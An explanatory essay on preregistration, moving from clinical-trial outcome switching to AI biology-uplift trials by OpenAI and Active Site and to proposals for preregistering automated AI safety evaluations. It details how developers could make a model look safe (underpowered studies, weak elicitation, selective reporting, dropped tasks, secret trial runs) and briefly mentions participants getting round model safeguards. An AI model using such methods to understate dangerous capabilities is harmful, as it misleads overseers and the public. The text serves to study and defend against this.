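The registrations with the best record were specific. A vague plan leaves authors free to choose among their results, which registration was meant to prevent. One trial in the COMPare audit measured depression and anxiety at six follow-ups over two years but had not named any of those times in advance. If a plan lists only "depression", six independent measurements would give a useless treatment a 26% chance of at least one false positive. Measurements of the same patients are not independent, so the real chance is lower, but it is still above the 5% for a single measurement. Another trial had three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period, in two registries and a protocol, so its authors could have reported any of the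 three sets and still followed one of their plans.

Someone also has to compare the plan with the paper. The *New England Journal of Medicine* told the COMPare team that any interested reader could do this, but the team's trained assessors needed between one and seven hours per trial. The team could find a protocol written before the trial for only 43% of the papers. *Annals* had described one protocol as available on request, but when the team asked for it, Gilead Sciences replied that it was confidential. Journals can make the comparison more easily, since an editor who notices a discrepancy can ask the authors about it before publication. In a Registered Report this check is part of the procedure, because the journal has already reviewed the plan when the finished paper arrives. In April 2016 *Annals* began requiring authors to submit the protocol for publication with the trial, though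 it said it had planned the change before the audit.

Finally, breaking the plan has to carry a penalty. Researchers who abandon the agreed method in a Registered Report risk losing the promise of publication, and Protzko and colleagues lost a prominent paper. Most of the researchers whom the COMPare team caught lost nothing. Under UK rules that took effect in April 2026, failing to register a trial or publish its results is an offence. *Clinical trials regulations* (Collett, 2026) explains that the medicines regulator can also refuse to approve a sponsor's new trials until the sponsor has put right its failures on earlier ones. That penalty may be harder to ignore than an uncollected fine.

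## Two experiments on AI help with biology, one of them preregistered

Before a developer can say that a model is safe to release, it often has to estimate uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than without it. The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomised trial. Researchers give some volunteers a model and the internet, give others only the internet, and compare how well the two groups do parts of a dangerous task or harmless substitutes for it. OpenAI published an early trial in January 2024, and a nonprofit called Active Site ran a larger one in 2025. Both teams reported that AI made no statistically significant difference to their main results, but only Active Site's team reported registering a plan in advance.

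### OpenAI's test of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4, then its leading model, and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet. In a supervised session of up to five hours, participants answered five research questions, one for each stage in developing a biological threat, and did no laboratory work.

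The experts used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. The students used the standard version, and some spent time trying to get round its safeguards. Specialists from the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific marked the answers for accuracy, completeness and innovation out of 10, without knowing who had used the model. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult the participants found it.

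Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy than experts without it, and students 0.25 points higher. The gains in completeness were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. The other three measures showed no clear difference. None of the results was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it made, and the company concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. It added that the study was not conclusive and that the model might well help experts find information about biological threats.

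Matthew Walsh (2024), who reviewed the experiment for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought that even this wording might overstate the result, because OpenAI had tested whether people could find information, not whether they could create a threat. The scoring may also have hidden some of what participants knew. Anyone who missed an early step earned no marks for later ones, and so could score about the same as someone who had found nothing.

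### The dispute over the correction

OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which limits false positives by dividing the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. The company tested five measures on each of five tasks in two groups, experts and students, for a total of 50 tests. If the correction covered all of them, each result had to meet a threshold of 0.1%. In a footnote, OpenAI said the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and so made no correction.

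In an essay published soon afterwards, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that the footnote contained the real finding. He wrote that the correction is meant for studies in which researchers try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis and report whichever one succeeds. OpenAI's experiment, he argued, had one obvious hypothesis, that the model makes people more accurate, and so needed only one test. Marcus called the result the opposite of p-hacking, because an unnecessary correction had made a significant effect look insignificant. He guessed that OpenAI had done this by accident.

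Some of Marcus's supporting arguments are weaker. He pointed out that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and that five coin flips would all come up tails only once in 32 attempts. But the tasks are not like separate coin flips, because the same experts did all five. If chance had put a few unusually able biologists in the GPT-4 group, they would have raised all five scores together. He also noted that on one task 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a high score, against 1 of the 25 without it. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a split at least that favourable to it about 17% of the time.

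His main objection is harder to dismiss, but there is a reasonable case for OpenAI's correction. The company used five measures and two kinds of participant, and it reported no plan, registered or otherwise, to single out total accuracy beforehand. Completeness or the number of people reaching a high score might have seemed an equally natural choice. Anyone who picks total accuracy after seeing the results is choosing among many possible analyses, and corrections are meant to offset that freedom. Without correction, 50 tests of a harmless model would produce two or three false alarms on average.

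But the correction made danger harder to detect. With 25 people in each group and the ordinary 5% threshold, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large enough to lift an average participant above three quarters of the comparison group. At a threshold of 0.1%, the effect must be about 1.1 standard deviations, enough to lift that participant above 86% of the group. OpenAI acknowledged that its sample could reveal only very large effects. It had kept the sample small partly to save money and time, and partly to limit how many people it exposed to dangerous information. It also acknowledged that standard statistical methods guard mainly against false positives, while in this field a false negative may do far more harm.

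A registered plan would have narrowed the argument. If OpenAI had named total accuracy as its main measure, it would have had to report a significant effect in its headline. If it had planned all 50 tests with a correction for multiple comparisons, critics could have objected to the design before anyone knew which side the objection would help. Marcus called for a larger study of experts, with a single preregistered test.

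OpenAI was unusually open in other ways. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists nine broadly similar public evaluations from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the research institute RAND, and OpenAI's is the only one with public data. For four of the nine, the developer did not report the number of participants. OpenAI withheld its full set of questions and its scoring guides because they could help someone plan an attack, so outsiders can reanalyse the scores but can't judge whether the questions were good.

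### The Active Site trial

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a paper on a small pilot study, reports a large gap between using AI to describe a dangerous design and carrying it out, especially for people without training. Active Site, formerly Panoplia Laboratories, tested this on a larger scale in an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report on the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

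The team recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It gave 77 access to the internet and to AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 access to the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally screen out dangerous requests. Participants worked alone with low-risk materials on five tasks that resembled parts of building a virus, over 39 four-hour sessions. They had safety training and a fully equipped laboratory, but no protocols.

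Before the participants started work, the team registered its main outcome, whether a person completed all three core tasks. An independent statistician assigned people to groups using a public source of random numbers, read at times the statistician had registered in advance. This made it hard for anyone to redraw the groups unnoticed. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The team registered its full statistical analysis plan after the trial had started, but before it learned which participants had used AI.

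Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about three quarters of the time (P = 0.759). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI having cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by about 2.6. Active Site points out in its own summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that one or two lucky participants could swing a result based on so few successes, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

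Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, which means that, given the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies in that range. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The AI group also got further through the work. For 21 of the 22 steps that the team monitored, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the other group.

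Because Hong and colleagues preregistered the core sequence as their main outcome, readers can tell that they chose it before they had any results. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded at one of the core tasks, compared with 63% of those without it (P = 0.025). Without preregistration, a team could have chosen this as its main finding to raise alarm, or the core sequence to reassure readers.

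### Changes to the plan and access to the data

Hong and colleagues disclose two changes that affected the main analysis. They replaced the registered z-test, which is unreliable when successes are rare, with Fisher's exact test. They also lowered the success threshold for one core task to a fifth of its original level, because they had not given participants enough material to reach the original threshold reliably. They made both changes before unblinding. They also changed two milestones for partial progress, one on the second day of the trial and the other before anyone had submitted a sample for that task.

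When the researchers changed the test, they knew that few people were succeeding, but not which group those people were in. A team in the COMPare audit had offered the same defence for changing its outcomes, but had not mentioned the change in its paper. Active Site's new test could not have altered the main conclusion, because both tests looked only for a benefit from AI and the AI group did slightly worse. The lower threshold may have increased the number of successes in either group, which would have made a difference between them easier to detect.

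The preregistration, the analysis plan, the analysis code and the program that assigned the groups are public. The paper's data availability statement lists the two plans but no data on individual participants. Anyone can recalculate the main result from four numbers in the paper, but checking the pooled estimate of 1.4 requires those data.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, funded the trial along with two philanthropic funders, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Hong and colleagues say that the funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it. However, the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, which authorised publication. Hong and colleagues also thank staff at several AI companies for help with the study's design and operation. Companies with an interest in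 a reassuring result therefore had several connections to the trial. Nothing in the paper suggests that they influenced the result, and the registered outcome would have made it harder for them to do so.

### Forecasts recorded before the results

Active Site also arranged for outsiders to predict its trial's results. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Active Site approached the researchers in August 2025, when the trial was already running, but they collected the forecasts before the results were available.

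| | Success with internet alone | Success with AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

These forecasts make the null result more informative. Four of 77 people succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 13% for the true success rate. That range excludes the 27% that the median forecaster expected, though it doesn't rule out a smaller benefit. Without the recorded forecasts, experts could have said afterwards that they had never expected novices to do well.

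Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how much the result mattered. Before seeing it, the median forecaster gave a 0.3% chance that humans would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. The researchers also asked them to imagine a later trial with newer models in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it, and the median estimate rose to 0.7%. If someone runs such a trial, these answers will show what the forecasters thought a large effect would mean before anyone had a reason to dismiss it.

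### Why a null result needs a different plan

In medicine, preregistration mainly restrains people who want a positive result, such as a company that earns money if its drug appears to work. But a developer that wants to call its model safe gains from a null result, in which researchers detect no effect. It can get one without p-hacking by recruiting too few people, choosing a task that almost nobody can complete, giving participants little help in using the model or applying an overly strict statistical correction. It could preregister all of these choices and follow the plan exactly.

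The sample size matters because it affects statistical power, the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Hong and colleagues had aimed for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% would with it. Actual success rates were far lower, and the team later calculated that the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant a rise from the internet group's 6.6% to about 12%.

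A null result from a study with 36% power is weak evidence that AI does nothing. Such a study returns a null result 95% of the time when AI does nothing and 64% of the time when AI doubles the odds of success. The likelihood ratio is 95/64, or about 1.5, so a reader who began with even odds between those two possibilities should end up only 60% confident that AI does nothing. With 95% power, the ratio would be 95/5 = 19 and the reader could be 95% confident. This calculation treats all null results alike, but Active Site's is somewhat stronger evidence than one that narrowly missed significance, because the AI group did slightly worse. To have 95% power at these low success rates, Active Site would have needed about 560 people in each group, or more than 1,100 in all.

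A plan for a safety study also has to specify how large an effect would still count as safe. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains that a non-significant result is not evidence that two things are the same, since a study that is too small will also produce one. Researchers who want to claim that a difference is negligible should declare the largest acceptable difference, called the margin, before they start. They can make the claim only if the whole confidence interval falls within the margin. For a safety claim, only the upper end of the interval matters, because evidence that the model makes dangerous work harder would not count against its safety.

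Active Site's result would support a safety claim under some margins but not others. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect that should cause concern. In a post for the AI evaluation organisation METR, one of the trial's authors mentions a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a larger effect that future trials might find. Neither figure was a margin for this trial, but its results can be compared with both, and with a doubling of the success rate.

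| Smallest increase that would count as unsafe | Upper end of the trial's 95% interval | Does the trial rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| 15 percentage points | about 7 percentage points | Yes |
| Fivefold | 2.6-fold | Yes |
| Twofold | 2.6-fold | No |

A developer that did not have to choose a margin in advance could pick one that its results satisfied. Choosing one in advance is difficult because nobody knows exactly how much danger a given increase in novices' skill would add. OpenAI said in 2024 that it did not know what level of increased access to information would be dangerous. The choice also depends partly on values, since a society might reasonably refuse even a small rise in the risk of a catastrophe. Readers can at least judge a stated margin, while a report of only "no significant difference" hides the question of how large an increase would matter.

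The plan also has to set in advance how much effort goes into elicitation, or bringing out everything the model can do. Poor elicitation makes a model look less capable, and so safer. In the Active Site trial, participants had four hours of training in using AI, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the units of text that models process. Heavier users did no better on the one task where the team checked this, so more use alone might not have helped. Hong and colleagues still warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

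Other studies suggest that the user's skill can matter a lot. In a RAND experiment on planning biological attacks, which Walsh reviewed alongside OpenAI's, some teams struggled to get round the models' safeguards. RAND then added a team with long experience of language models, and its average score was almost double that of the comparable teams. Its members were also good at reading scientific papers, so their skill with AI may not explain the whole gap. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI helped novices greatly with biology tasks on a computer, but that novices with AI often did worse than the AI working alone. A developer could therefore get a low estimate of uplift by recruiting people who use its model badly. To prevent this, the plan should specify the participants' training, the tools available to them and whether the safeguards are switched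 off.

Researchers disagree about how strict the threshold for statistical significance should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, because false positives in a young field can set bad precedents. For studies of dangerous uplift, Vaccaro and colleagues would put avoiding false negatives ahead of avoiding false positives. They recommend that such studies keep the threshold at 5%, have at least 95% power to detect the smallest worrying effect, and use lenient corrections for multiple tests, reporting uncorrected results alongside. With the sample size and success rates that Active Site had planned for, a 0.5% threshold would have reduced its study's power from about 90% to about 65%.

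The second approach makes more sense for a study whose main purpose is to warn of danger, because a stricter threshold makes it easier to report no effect. But it also produces more false alarms, which could lead companies to restrict models that help ordinary scientists and might teach readers to ignore warnings. Using a single main outcome avoids much of this conflict because it needs no correction, though the plan must then justify that outcome carefully. Active Site's choice of the full core sequence was sensible in principle, because a novice who fails at one stage cannot finish the process. But the sequence was so demanding that few people in either group completed it, and small differences in skill went undetected.

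Automated tests can have low power too. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) estimated the power of eight common sets of safety questions, meaning the chance that each would detect that one model gives harmful answers half as often as another. When the worse model gave harmful answers 1% of the time, power ranged from 15% to 59%. Researchers would need about 3,700 questions per model to reach 80%. A developer could therefore report no significant difference between its new model and an older one even if the new model gave harmful answers twice as often.

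Setting an upper limit on one model's rate of harm is easier than comparing two models. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 representative questions, a reader can be 95% confident that its true rate on such questions is below about 0.6%. The reader can then compare this limit with the number of people who will use the model. At a rate of 0.6%, a million similar requests would still produce about 6,000 harmful answers.

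### The time and money a trial takes

Developers rarely run studies as thorough as Active Site's before releasing a model. According to the METR post, companies usually have between a few days and a few weeks from the end of training to the planned release, while a rigorous trial can take many weeks to run and much longer to prepare. Four new frontier models came out during Active Site's trial. The team gave participants access to two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, as they became available, but Claude Opus 4.1 arrived only in the final week. The results, which describe mid-2025 models, came out in February 2026, six months after the last session.

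The trial cost $1.9 million. The METR post compares this with estimates of $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading sets of biology test questions, and argues that skilled staff are scarcer than money. Four people had worked on the trial full time for more than a year. Most of the costs are fixed, so testing another model would add relatively little once the participants are in place. Developers could share the expense or leave the trials to public institutes.

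Since a trial for every release is impractical, the METR post proposes running trials about twice a year and using the results to check whether quicker tests predict what people can actually do. Companies would still run the quick tests before each release, and would develop safeguards ahead of time so that they could strengthen them promptly if a trial found a larger effect. The proposal depends on being able to reverse a release. A company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall weights that others have downloaded. If a trial finishes six months after the weights are released, its results can still measure the danger, but the company can no longer prevent the release.

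## Proposals to preregister AI evaluations

The Active Site trial was so slow and expensive that its organisers could hardly have repeated it in private until they got a result they liked. But most tests in a model report are automated. A program sends the model a set of questions or tasks and scores the replies, and trying another version of the test can take seconds and cost a few cents. Several research groups have proposed that evaluators register plans for such tests in advance, as investigators do for clinical trials. The proposals differ on when to register and what the plan should contain.

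### Why automated tests invite selective reporting

Vaccaro points out that experiments on how AI agents behave are cheap to run and leave researchers many choices. A researcher can try hundreds of versions, publish one and leave no record of the rest. Experiments on people also leave many choices, but recruiting and paying participants makes it expensive to try them all. Standard machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to run, but their fixed questions and scoring limit the choices.

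Vaccaro writes about studies that treat models like participants in psychology experiments, but a developer testing for danger has the same freedom. It chooses the model version, the prompt wording, the tools, the token limit, the number of retries after a failed attempt and the scoring rule. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 dangerous questions and answers 21 of the other 70 correctly. It scores 21% if refusals count as failures and 30% if the developer leaves them out. Both rules are defensible, but if the danger threshold is 25%, the model crosses it only under the second.

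A developer can also get a low score by luck. Suppose a model has a 25% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and the threshold is 20%. The model has about a 10% chance of scoring below the threshold in a single run. If the developer runs the test ten times and reports only the lowest score, that chance rises to about 65%, even if the developer changes no settings.

Published results vary from one tester to another. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered more than 100,000 results covering 5,816 models. Where more than one organisation had reported the same measure for the same model, the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Honest testers can choose different settings, so the differences are not evidence of cheating. But readers usually can't find out why the scores differ. For 96.5% of combinations of model, test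 and measure, the public record lacked at least one basic setting that an outsider would need to repeat the run.

Developers have a reason to prefer some results to others. Carro, Burnell and colleagues (2026) looked at recent system cards from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in *PREP-Eval* and found very little about why the companies had chosen their tests, or whether they had run others that they did not report.

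### 2,430 versions of one experiment

To show how much these choices can matter, Vaccaro ran a simulation on anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. People who have just considered whether a river is longer than 5,000 kilometres will usually guess a greater length than people who have considered 500. Vaccaro tested whether language models do the same, using nine models, three system prompts (general instructions that precede the question), three distances between the anchor and a reasonable answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for handling outliers. Every combination of these is a possible experiment:

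9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430.

Vaccaro scored each version on an index where zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The scores ranged from strongly negative, meaning the estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could therefore have reported that models show human-like anchoring, no anchoring, or the reverse. They could also have picked three models from different companies that happened to agree and presented them as a robustness check.

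The simulation probably exaggerates how much freedom a careful researcher would have. Each version used a single question, whereas most studies would average over several, and some of the variation must reflect real differences between models. Vaccaro presents the simulation as an illustration and takes no position on whether models are prone to anchoring. It shows the range of answers a researcher could reach by searching for a particular one, but not how often researchers do this.

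### Vaccaro's template

Vaccaro's proposed registration form covers most of these choices. Researchers give the model's exact version and the date they used it, because a company can change a model without renaming it. If the weights are public, they also give the weight file's hash, a short code computed from its contents, and say whether they compressed the model. They record the settings that control randomness, the limits on tokens and time, and the number of retries.

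Next they copy in every prompt word for word, including system messages and any worked examples, since small changes in wording can alter a model's behaviour. If the model can search documents, they describe those documents and how the search selects them.

Researchers then use the form to report how many prompts they tried in earlier trial runs, on which models, and whether the results shaped their hypotheses. Vaccaro considers it normal to draft fifteen prompts before settling on one. Readers still need to know about the earlier drafts, since the researchers may have kept the fifteenth prompt because it gave the answer they expected.

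For the main analysis, researchers name the outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting the result. They label any other analysis as exploratory. If another AI model will mark the answers, they give its version and instructions. They also say how they will treat refusals and garbled replies. This would settle the choice between 21% and 30% before anyone knew either figure.

Researchers who want to show that a result holds across several models or prompts must list them all in advance and report them all. Three supporting results are much better evidence if the researchers planned only three tests than if they tried six. The plan can also state how the researchers will respond to surprises. In one of Vaccaro's examples, they switch to harder questions from a reserve set if a pilot shows accuracy above 90%.

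Finally, researchers say which outputs, data and code they will share, and attest that they have not begun collecting data.

The form sets no minimum standard for any of this, so a developer that wants a low score on a dangerous task could register a weak prompt and a small token limit, though readers could see both.

### The six phases of PREP-Eval

Carro and colleagues offer a procedure for the whole evaluation, adapted from one that data analysts have used since the late 1990s. It has six phases:

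1. **Goals and objectives.** Evaluators say what the evaluation is for, what it will measure, what would count as success and what resources they have.
2. **Evaluation design.** They choose their methods, justify the choice and specify the analysis.
3. **Project plan.** They write the plan, circulate it for comment and register it in a time-stamped repository.
4. **Data collection.** They set up the test, run pilots, collect the full data and clean them.
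5. **Data analysis.** They explore the data, carry out the planned analysis and check its assumptions.
6. **Conclusions and review.** They interpret the results, review how the evaluation went, decide what to do next and complete the registration with a final report.

Registration therefore comes at the end of the third phase, before any pilot. Vaccaro's form allows evaluators to run pilots first and describe them in the plan. Registering first gives readers more information, because they can see what the evaluators intended before the model had answered any questions. It also leads to more amendments, since pilots are meant to show what needs changing.

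Evaluators record these amendments as they make them and explain every departure from the plan in the final report. Carro and colleagues suggest using a version-control system such as GitHub, which stores each draft. They accept any departure that the evaluators can explain clearly. This rule is lenient because the procedure lets evaluators revise the analysis after a first look at the data, when a plausible reason is easy to find. Readers should treat an analysis revised at that stage as exploratory, however good the explanation.

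A complete record can also be too long to use. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), a registered audit of how test rules affect model rankings, logged 147 amendments. Few readers will read them all, so it helps that the paper discloses the ones affecting a hypothesis where they matter.

Carro and colleagues tried their procedure on six cases, but five were existing studies, for which they filled in the forms afterwards. The exercise suggests that the forms fit many kinds of evaluation, but it provides no evidence that evaluators who use them report results more honestly.

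### Plans made before a test exists

A developer can bias a test in its own favour through its choice of tasks. Suppose a company drafts 500 tasks, tries them on its model and keeps the 200 on which the model performs worst. It could then register a flawless plan for running those 200 tasks without disclosing how it chose them.

In a checklist drawn from 52 papers on evaluation practice, Reuel and colleagues ask test developers to register a test's design before building it. The design should state what the test will measure, what claims it will support, what kinds of task it will contain, how much access to the model it needs, and the rules for including or excluding tasks. If the company had registered such rules, it would have had to either disclose that it dropped 300 tasks or break its own plan.

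The checklist includes a second commitment, made after evaluators build the test and before they use it. They register their hypotheses, thresholds, decision rules, expected scores and which results they will report. During the run, they log each deviation with the time and the reason.

These requests appear in an appendix, and the online platform that Reuel and colleagues built does not collect such plans. It uses information that testers have already published, because earlier schemes that asked people to fill in new forms attracted few users. Visitors can see which settings are missing from a result, but must look in a separate registry for any plan.

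### A worked example

Imagine that a developer called Larkfield is about to release a model. Its policy requires extra safeguards if the model can complete 20% or more of a set of 200 hacking tasks. Before running the test, Larkfield registers this plan:

| Entry | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model completes fewer than 20% of the tasks |
| Model | The final release candidate with its safeguards switched off; any later change to the weights requires a new test |
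| Tasks | All 200, after a check before the run that each one works |
| Prompts | Three, attached word for word |
| Effort | One attempt per task with each prompt, using up to two million tokens and a tool for running code |
| Retries and refusals | Retry only after a server fault; count refusals as failures; treat the test as invalid if the model refuses more than 5% of tasks |
| Scoring | An automatic script, attached |
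| Main result | The highest of the three success rates, with its 95% confidence interval |
| Decision | Release without extra safeguards only if the whole interval is below 20% |
| Earlier runs | Twelve prompts tried on the previous model, with their scores |
| Reporting | All three success rates on all 200 tasks, and every change to the plan |

Larkfield uses the highest rate because an attacker would use whichever prompt worked best. Here are three ways the test might turn out, with the report that Larkfield publishes in each case:

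| Case | Actual success rates | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9%, 11% and 13% | 9%, 11% and 13% of tasks, with 13% as the main result (interval 9% to 18%) |
| B | 12%, 14% and 24% | 12% of tasks (interval 8% to 17%) |
| C | 15%, 17% and 21% | 7%, 8% and 11% of tasks, with 11% as the main result (interval 7% to 16%), after removing 30 faulty tasks |

All three reports look reassuring when read on their own, although A looks the least reassuring. A reader who compares them with the plan can see that only A followed it.

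In case B, the published figure is accurate, but Larkfield promised three success rates and reported only one. The main result should have been 24%, with an interval of 19% to 30%, and the company should have added the safeguards. Even if Larkfield never releases the other two figures, readers can tell from the plan that they are missing and that the report is selective.

Case C is less clear, because Larkfield disclosed the change and may have had a good reason for it, such as discovering that solutions to those 30 tasks were available online. But the staff removed the tasks after seeing the results, and the model had solved 24 of the 30 with the best prompt. On all 200 tasks, the highest success rate was 21%, with an interval of 16% to 27%, so the plan still required safeguards. A reader can't tell from the plan whether the tasks were faulty, but knows to ask for the result with them included.

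Even in case A, the plan does not establish that the 200 tasks measure the danger. Barnett and Thiergart's related proposal in *Declare and Justify* (2024) would help. They want regulators to require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and to have outside experts review them. Larkfield would then have to argue that it had considered the important kinds of attack, that a model which fails these tasks would also fail at real attacks, and that its prompts brought out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart thought developers could not yet justify many such assumptions, and that development should stop if the justification was inadequate.

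### Exploration and short deadlines

Much safety testing looks for unexpected results, which researchers cannot specify in advance. Vaccaro replies, as do Carro and colleagues, that registration still lets researchers explore as long as they label the results as exploratory. Carro and colleagues also concede that their procedure is poorly suited to purely exploratory work.

How much this objection matters depends on what the developer wants to claim. If testers happen to find a way to make a model reveal dangerous information, others can confirm the problem by repeating the steps. A plan is most useful when the developer claims that the model stayed below a threshold, because that claim depends on how hard the developer looked and whether it reported everything it found.

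The rush before a release is a more practical difficulty. Carro and colleagues say their procedure is not well suited to very short timelines. But a developer can write most of a plan before training ends and reuse it for the next model. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) proposes that companies state before training what capabilities they expect, which internal and external teams will test the model, and what support those teams will have. Outsiders could then check at release whether the companies had done what they said they would. Preregistration may even save time. According to Carro and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, says it uses preregistration to speed up its evaluations while maintaining quality.

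Late changes to the model are harder to deal with. A company may retrain or adjust a model in the final week, after the planned test. Larkfield's plan requires a new test in that case, which could delay the release. A company in a hurry might prefer a vaguer plan that lets it apply the old result to the new version.

### Sealed plans

Publishing a detailed plan for a test of biological or hacking skills could help someone who wanted to do harm. The plan might list the steps the developer considers most difficult, or include prompts that draw out dangerous answers. Publishing it could also spoil the test if the tasks ended up in a later model's training data.

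A developer can avoid this by keeping the plan private and publishing only its hash. A common method, SHA-256, turns a document of any length into a 64-character hash. The same document always gives the same hash, but changing one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to write a different document with the same hash. The developer posts the hash in a public registry, which records the date. Later, the developer shows the plan to an auditor, who computes the hash again. If the two hashes match, the developer has not altered the plan since that date.

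If the sealed document is short and predictable, an outsider can guess its contents by hashing likely versions until one matches, so the developer should add a long string of random characters before sealing it. The developer could also seal ten plans with different thresholds and later open only the one that suited its results. To prevent this, the registry has to show how many plans each developer has filed, and the developer has to account for all of them.

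Reuel and colleagues' checklist includes hashes of unpublished plans. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes a fuller system with four levels of disclosure. Researchers may publish everything, publish with sensitive parts removed, share the material with vetted outsiders, or delay its release until the risk has fallen. For each restriction, a committee with at least one independent member would record in a public log which categories of material were withheld, and would set a date or condition for reconsidering the decision. The members would sign the entry, and others could challenge it. Navaie compares this to the drug industry, where companies publish their trial protocols but keep their manufacturing methods secret.

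Ordinary readers still learn less from a sealed plan than from an open one. In case B, they could have noticed the missing success rates only if an auditor had opened the plan and been free to disclose its contents. Larkfield could reduce this problem by publishing most of its plan and sealing only the prompts and tasks, because the number of prompts, the token limit, the main result and the decision rule would be of little use to an attacker.

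### Published code

Computer scientists often favour publishing code rather than preregistration, because anyone can then rerun an AI experiment cheaply, which is impossible with a trial on people. On similar grounds, Horton and colleagues doubted in 2023 that preregistration has much benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds.

Vaccaro replies that published code lets others reproduce the reported result but does not show what the researchers tried before it. If Larkfield had published the code for the 12% result in case B, anyone with the model could have run it and confirmed the figure without learning of the prompt that scored 24%. Vaccaro also argues that registration is more useful when evaluations are easy to rerun, because researchers can more easily search for a convenient result. Scientists who review existing studies face a similar temptation, since they can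 reanalyse the same papers with little effort, and registering such reviews has become widely accepted.

The case for open code is stronger than this reply suggests when outsiders also have the model and the tasks, because they can then write their own prompts and might discover the 24% themselves. A preregistered plan can't do this, because it covers only what its author thought of or was willing to try. But Vaccaro doubts that reviewers with tight deadlines will do this work, and before a release outsiders usually have neither the model nor the tasks. Open code and preregistration work best together, and Vaccaro's form includes a question about whether researchers will share their code.

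### Private trial runs

A time stamp proves that a plan existed on a given date, but not that its author had no results by then. Clinical trial investigators would struggle to treat hundreds of patients in secret before registering. But Larkfield could try 12 prompts on its release candidate in an afternoon, pick the three with the lowest scores and register those. It could then repeat the test, follow its plan exactly and report a low figure.

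Vaccaro's form would force Larkfield to disclose this trial run or lie about it. Vaccaro accepts that dishonest researchers can lie, but argues that a written statement makes deception riskier. How much riskier depends on the chance of discovery. An employee could reveal the truth, or an auditor could find the earlier run in the company's logs. Navaie would make discovery more likely by requiring records that nobody can alter unnoticed and by choosing some important safety claims by lottery for independent verification.

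Carro and colleagues suggest a different deterrent, which is to have outsiders comment on the registered plan. If the evaluators change the plan in response, results from a secret trial run may no longer apply. Larkfield would lose its advantage if a reviewer insisted on adding two of their own prompts.

The most reliable solution is to register before a trial run is possible. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) did this for an academic study. The researchers first tested 11 configurations on 14 existing models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. On 25 March 2026, they registered their protocol and a rule for which future models would count. They ran the main test on Grok 4.20, the first model to qualify, and used five later models to check whether the result persisted. They could not have done trial runs on models that had not been released, although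 their results from older models may have given them a good idea of what to expect.

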